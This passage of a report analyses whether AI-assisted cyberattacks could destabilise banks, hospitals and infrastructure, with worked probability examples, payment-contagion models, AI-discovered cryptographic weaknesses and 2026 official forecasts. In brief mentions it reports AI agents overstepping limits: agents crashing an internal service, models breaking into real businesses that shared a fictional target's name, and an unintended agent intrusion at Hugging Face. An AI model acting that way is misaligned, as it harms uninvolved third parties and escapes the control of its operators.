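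Both sides have some commercial interest in the answer. Insurers can sell more cover if customers fear a catastrophe, but they also need investors to believe the losses would be bearable. Johansmeyer discloses in his slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), that he does some cyber insurance broking, and he argues that exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of that market.

### Disruptions in 2026

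Some attacks in 2026 interrupted essential public services. IANS's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Local Governments Across Four States* (2026) describes a week in August in which several US local governments reported attacks. One of the attacks, in California, affected emergency call routing and crew dispatch, as well as finance and public works. IANS's summary does not mention AI.

No AI-assisted attack that companies or national agencies had described by early December is known to have caused disruption on the scale of the attacks on Costa Rica or Change Healthcare. Britain's NCSC reported some interruptions to online services, while the Swiss cases involved no major outages. Some of the year's ordinary ransomware attacks may have involved AI without anyone finding out.

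## Arguments about automation and the stability of institutions

No earlier cyberattack permanently brought down a government or a national power grid, but the attackers were all people with limited time. Those who expect automated attacks to do more damage argue that AI will remove this limit, or that it will let attackers hit many institutions at once through something those institutions share. Sceptics reply that defenders have the same models, and that better software does not change attackers' trade-offs or interests. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an intruder gets in, which tests of hacking skill do not measure.

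### More attacks than responders can handle

A victim recovers more slowly if everyone who could help is busy. Suppose a country's specialist teams can work on ten severe incidents at a time and need three weeks for each. They can finish about 3.3 a week, so they keep up if three new incidents arrive each week. If four arrive each week, the backlog grows by two every three weeks. After a year, about 35 victims are waiting, and the invented hospital would wait roughly ten weeks for help if it joined the end of the queue.

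AI agents let a small group run many attacks at once, so the number of attempts will probably keep growing. Severe attacks are less certain to outgrow defenders' capacity to respond. AI can also speed up investigations, as it did at Hugging Face. If ten teams each needed two weeks per incident instead of three, for example, they could finish five a week. Criminals may also run short of people, since someone usually has to negotiate with each victim.

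In April, Britain's NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The agency says the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, so a newer figure would test the argument better.

### Less time to react

Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) work for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the stability of the world's financial system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, they warn that attack and defence at machine speed could outpace human response. They are more worried about this than about new types of attack.

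The concern about faster attacks matters most where defenders use the time between a break-in and the final harm, and many do not. A hospital that takes 14 days to notice intruders, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, is little worse off if they need only one day to do the harm. Extra speed would do more harm to a bank whose staff watch its network all night, because they might have stopped a slower attack.

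The Indian payment frauds are evidence that agents can cut the time between entry and harm from days to hours. No one has tested whether automatic defences can make up for this in a working institution. A program can block a suspicious account within seconds, but a bank's safest reaction may be to disconnect from the payment system, which would stop its customers' wage and bill payments. If a false alarm led the bank to disconnect, it would cause some of the same disruption as an attack.

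### More people able to attack

AI might also give destructive people skills that only governments and experienced criminals used to have. In Britain, however, most attacks on infrastructure already seem to come from skilled attackers. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believed about 75% were linked to states.

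If AI doubled the number of incidents caused by everyone other than states, from about 50 to 100, and made no difference to states, the total would rise by only a quarter. But the number of incidents is a poor measure of their severity, and a state spying quietly may do less immediate harm than one extremist who wants to shut down a water company.

Agents have clearly lowered the skill needed for an intrusion. Nobody knows how many people want to bring down an institution and lack only the skill to do it. Attackers would also have to keep the institution from recovering, perhaps by attacking it repeatedly while its staff rebuilt systems and the police looked for them. The cyber ranges end once the agent has taken over the network, so they don't test whether an agent could prevent recovery.

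### Failures with a common cause

Common-mode failure is the most mathematical of the arguments. Suppose that each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, and that the outages are independent. The probability that exactly k banks fail is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks from 100. Adding the results for k = 10 up to k = 100 gives about 8 in 100 million. Ten or more banks would fail together about once in 36,000 years.

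Now suppose that one supplier, which fails on 1% of days, causes every outage. Each bank is as reliable as before, and the average is still one bank outage a day, but all 100 banks now fail at once.

| Source of each bank's 1% daily risk | Chance that ten or more fail on a given day | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate causes | 8 in 100 million | Once in 36,000 years |
| One-tenth from a shared supplier, the rest separate | 1 in 1,000 | Once in three years |
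| Entirely from a shared supplier | 1 in 100 | Once in 100 days |

Even a small shared risk largely determines the result. A regulator who examined the banks one at a time could miss the difference between the three cases, because each bank's failure rate is the same in all of them.

Automation endangers such a system more by making failures less independent than by making separate attacks more common. An agent that tries one exploit on all 100 banks in an afternoon can itself be a common cause of failure, even if the banks use different suppliers, as long as enough of them have the same flaw. More frequent separate attacks would have a limited effect. Doubling each bank's independent risk to 2% makes ten or more simultaneous failures about 450 times as likely, but they would still happen only once in 80 years.

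Defenders can also create common causes of failure. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, warned in June that rushed or badly done patching could add to problems. CrowdStrike's faulty update is an example of how this could happen. If most organisations search their code with the same two or three AI models, they may also miss the same flaws.

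No one yet knows whether an automated attacker could disable a well-defended supplier for long. One criminal group used agents to steal data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, but the attack did not stop the customers' work. Adrian and colleagues recommend controls that limit how far a breach can spread. In the example, if the banks were divided equally among 20 independent suppliers, one supplier's failure would stop only five banks.

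### A payment stoppage at one large bank

Disruption at one bank can also spread to banks that don't share a supplier with it, because each bank relies on incoming payments to make its own. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) models the effects of an attack that interrupts these payments in the US wholesale payments network, which banks use for large transfers.

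In the main scenario, the attacked bank can receive payments but cannot send any for a day. Suppose bank B starts the day with $10 billion and expects to send $30 billion to the attacked bank, A, and receive $30 billion from it. If A stops sending, B can pay A only the first $10 billion before running out, and the money A receives stays there, where nobody can use it. B may then fail to pay bank C, which never dealt with A.

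Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the knock-on effects of an attack on any one of the five busiest banks would impair 31% of the network on average, and considerably more on some days. They had put the average at 38% in the working paper, so the figure depends somewhat on how they calculated it.

The damage grows if other banks hold on to their cash because they don't know who will pay them. The payments they fail to make could then exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP, or more than $140 billion if annual GDP is about $21 trillion, roughly its 2020 level. Banks could make many of these payments later, so the total is not a measure of lost output. An impaired bank is unusually short of money that day, but it doesn't necessarily fail, and the central bank could lend it more.

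Eisenbach and colleagues also ran a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and looks for attacks that could cause it. They reported in the working paper that interruptions starting at a group of small banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair a significant part of the system. This matters for automation because attackers might find several small banks easier to enter than one very large one.

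Eisenbach and colleagues' model of a cyberattack on a bank's payments does not estimate how likely such an attack is. They call their method a pre-mortem because it begins by assuming that the attack has succeeded. AI could make a successful attack more likely, or allow attacks on several banks on the same day, but it does not change how a stoppage spreads from bank to bank. Whether AI agents could stop a major bank's payments for a whole day is untested. Brookings' *The future of financial stability and cyber risk* describes a centre that eight leading US financial institutions, already aware of the problem, created in 2016 to work on systemic cyber risk.

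A stoppage caused by a cyberattack would do more harm when banks were already short of cash, and an attacker inside a bank's network could wait for such a day. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) point out in *When It Rains, It Pours* that earlier research tended to treat cyberattacks and financial conditions as independent. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in a letter that high asset prices and weaknesses in government debt and private credit could lead to a disorderly fall in markets (FSB, 2026). A cyberattack could make such a fall worse even if something else had caused it.

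### A loss of confidence

A bank lends or invests most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that this makes even a sound bank vulnerable. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, and if enough depositors do so, the bank fails.

Bank runs can now happen very quickly. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on one day in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Those customers were reacting to real losses, not a cyberattack. After an attack, customers might not know whether the bank had lost money or whether its records were still correct. If AI helped attackers hit several banks in a week, customers of other banks might wonder whether theirs would be attacked too.

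The IMF has made this argument cautiously. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) reports the IMF's view that extreme losses from a cyber incident could cause funding strains and raise doubts about solvency. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* quotes a stronger statement, that such risks "could destabilise the financial system if not managed carefully". Both statements describe what could happen under bad conditions, without giving a probability.

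In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, the IMF found modest withdrawals from smaller US banks after cyberattacks, but no significant runs. Most households have little reason to rush to withdraw their money, because their deposits are insured. An outage can also slow a run, because customers can't move money while the bank's systems are down, though they may all try when service returns. Automation could increase the number of banks affected and prolong the uncertainty. But the argument that this would cause runs depends on the untested assumption that customers would react to a wave of attacks very differently from how they have reacted to single ones.

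### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Two institutions with no supplier in common probably still rely on the same cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

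The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs will not remove them, and organisations have to switch to other algorithms. The two companies say the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected.

The companies and agencies have not said which algorithms are weak. NIST named none in its only statement, on 3 December, and gave no technical details (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. RSA and elliptic curves are two of the most widely used families of algorithms.

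A weakness in an encryption algorithm may be impractical to exploit. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm takes 2^128 steps and a new one takes 2^100. The new attack is more than 200 million times faster, but a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the attack took 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks. The public does not know which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

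The NSA and its partners see no "immediate and widespread threat", while a separate NSA notice quoted by Tsai refers to a "significant threat". One explanation for the difference is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. This matters much more for patient records, which stay sensitive for decades, than for a payment that clears today.

Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid, and said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so outsiders can't tell how independently the NCSC checked it.

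Forged digital signatures would probably be a worse outcome for institutions than stolen secrets or any other result. Computers accept a software update if its signature shows that it came from the software's maker. Someone who could forge signatures might send a malicious update to thousands of organisations, much as the attackers behind NotPetya did by getting into one company's update system. If forging each signature took weeks on a supercomputer, attackers would have to choose a few valuable targets, such as the makers of widely used software, but if it took little computing power, almost any institution using the weak algorithm could be a target.

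AI has already undermined the assumption that years of human study had found the important weaknesses in these algorithms. Nobody outside a small group can judge whether a practical attack will arrive before institutions have switched to new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. The NCSC has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for Britain's highest-priority systems. The two companies know more than almost anyone about the discovery, so their haste is some evidence that it is serious, although they also have unusually valuable secrets to protect.

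Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The figure probably refers to the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, and digital signatures may be further behind. Phones and browsers will switch through automatic updates, but a hospital may have scanners whose makers no longer update them.

Moving everyone to the same new standards also makes everyone dependent on them. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind some of those standards. Whitehouse called that research "not in the same ballpark" as the undisclosed discovery. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can replace an algorithm, since any one might fail.

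A more hopeful interpretation is that AI could find weaknesses in algorithms before institutions adopt them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought it was an excellent time for AI to become good at such work because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway. Fixing a weakness in a proposed algorithm costs much less than fixing it after banks have adopted the algorithm.

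### Whether more investment favours defenders

Green's point is part of a broader argument for defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this can help attackers at first and defenders later. They applied this argument to the search for software flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so they have 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws on average.

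| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As models improve, attackers' advantage grows until each side finds half of the flaws, then shrinks as defenders find nearly all of them. Better AI could therefore make the next few years more dangerous and later years safer, even if both sides always have equally good models.

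The calculation assumes that finding a flaw is enough to remove it. Suppose that each side finds 90% of the 100 flaws, and the hospital installs only half of the fixes. Attackers who learn of flaws from the published fixes can use the 45 that the hospital left open and nine of the ten that defenders missed, or 54 in total. Automation improves discovery, but whether institutions can install fixes at the same pace remains untested. New software also keeps adding flaws, so the total may not stay at 100.

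Defenders who use the same models as attackers keep some lasting advantages, such as access to the source code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that signatories of an August open letter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Both companies sell such models and so have an interest in saying this, but the thousands of flaws that software companies have fixed in their own products support the claim.

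However, access to models is uneven. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) predicts that tools like Mythos Preview will become widespread despite Anthropic's early restrictions. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concludes that AI strengthens both sides but that costs may favour attackers. It says the medium-term outcome depends on who has access to the best tools, how much computing power they have, and what they stand to gain.

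Institutions may also spend too little on defence even when good tools are available. Adrian and colleagues attribute this partly to limited private incentives. If an outage would cost a bank $10 million and its customers and other banks $40 million, the bank has a financial reason to spend up to $10 million on preventing it, but spending up to $50 million would be worthwhile for society. AI tools that make defence cheaper don't remove that gap, which is one reason regulators set minimum standards.

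### Speed, intensity and control

Political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer doubts that cyberattacks can achieve as much as strategists expect. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argued that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, because they work through systems that their victims designed and run. To cause severe damage, they need to study those systems, which takes time and gives the victim more chances to notice them. If they hurry, the attack may do little or have effects they didn't intend.

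He based the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine. The attackers who cut off electricity in 2015 prepared carefully, but customers lost power for only a few hours. NotPetya did far more damage but spread well beyond Ukraine, including to companies in Russia.

AI could weaken the trade-off between the speed and intensity of cyberattacks. Agents can map a network in hours, and one espionage group had them test exploits on copies of the target's equipment before using them. It is more doubtful that attackers could control the agents. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal service by overusing it, and models from several companies broke into real businesses that shared a name with a fictional target. A government that wanted to send a limited warning to a rival would have good reason not to let such agents act without restrictions.

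That restrains only attackers who care about control. Someone who wants as much disruption as possible may accept damage in the wrong places. There is also little evidence on whether agents can work out how to cause long-lasting physical damage in an unfamiliar power station or water plant. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's industrial cyber range is a step towards this, but the range is undefended and much smaller than a national grid.

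### Why capable attackers hold back

Several governments could probably do more damage to their rivals' institutions than they have done. They may hold back because they fear retaliation, want to keep their access for spying, or depend on the same banks and trade. Criminals usually need victims who can still pay. These reasons don't weaken just because hacking gets easier. Britain's NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

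An increase in the number of capable groups could still matter, even if each group is as restrained as before. Suppose that 20 groups can attack a country's infrastructure, and each has an independent 1% chance of attempting a destructive attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is 18%. With 200 such groups, it is 87%. Most attempts might fail, but newcomers might also be less restrained than governments, which have more to lose.

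Incentives can also change suddenly, particularly in a war. The record of restraint comes mainly from periods when the most capable states were not fighting each other directly, so it is weak evidence of what they would do in a direct war.

The Hugging Face intrusion raises a different problem, because nobody had decided to attack the company. Arguments based on incentives rely on a person weighing the consequences before serious damage occurs. This becomes less likely as attackers and developers give agents more freedom, though no known accidental intrusion has shut down an essential service.

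### Official findings and forecasts

Official bodies have published many warnings about AI and cyberattacks in 2026, some describing attacks or capabilities already observed and others predicting what could happen. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury did both in a joint statement in May, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

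| Source | Present situation | Forecast or possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on the UK financial authorities | Models may exceed skilled practitioners in some areas | Misuse could increase risks to financial stability |
| Adrian and colleagues, IMF staff | AI is speeding up and broadening the discovery of flaws | Shared infrastructure could increase systemic risk |
| *A Mythos moment?*, Bank for International Settlements | AI increases the speed and scale of attacks and strengthens defence | Costs may favour attackers |
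| FSB | Models show growing autonomy and threat capabilities | AI may materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk |
| RUSI, on the NCSC | Over 200 infrastructure incidents in a year, about 75% with suspected state links | None |
| NSA and partners | AI companies have found weaknesses in current cryptography | Criminals and adversaries will inevitably use advanced AI |

When these bodies write about the present, they describe capabilities, flaws and incidents. They mention destabilisation only as a possibility, usually with "could" or "may". Several of them exist partly to warn about unlikely disasters, so mentioning one does not mean they expect it.

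In November, the NCSC made a more specific forecast, which news organisations reported differently. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) says that such attacks are "likely" by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that Britain should be prepared for one, and that China is probably the best equipped to carry it out. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) refers specifically to AI-powered ransomware. Computer Weekly had earlier reported that the agency expected attackers to use AI against known vulnerabilities by 2028.

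On the scale British government analysts use, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. Even if the NCSC used the word in that sense, the forecast is hard to interpret without knowing what would count as an AI-powered attack. Both a failed attempt on one water company and a week-long blackout might count. Three weeks after the British forecast, Switzerland confirmed attacks by AI agents on operators of critical infrastructure. The attacks caused no major outages. A similar attack in Britain could make the forecast correct but provide almost no evidence of destabilisation.

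Other warnings set shorter timelines. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, put the timeline at months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The August open letter, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, also said organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected many threats to hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure. Many of these companies sell AI or security products, and all of them chose to sign, so their agreement does not show what experts in general believe.

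Attacks by AI agents became more common in the autumn, which partly supports both warnings, but neither included a prediction of how many essential services would fail or for how long. A more useful forecast would list each member of a named panel with their probability for a precisely defined event, such as an AI-run attack before the end of 2028 that stops a country's main payment system for more than 24 hours. Readers could then see how much the experts disagreed and later check who had been right.
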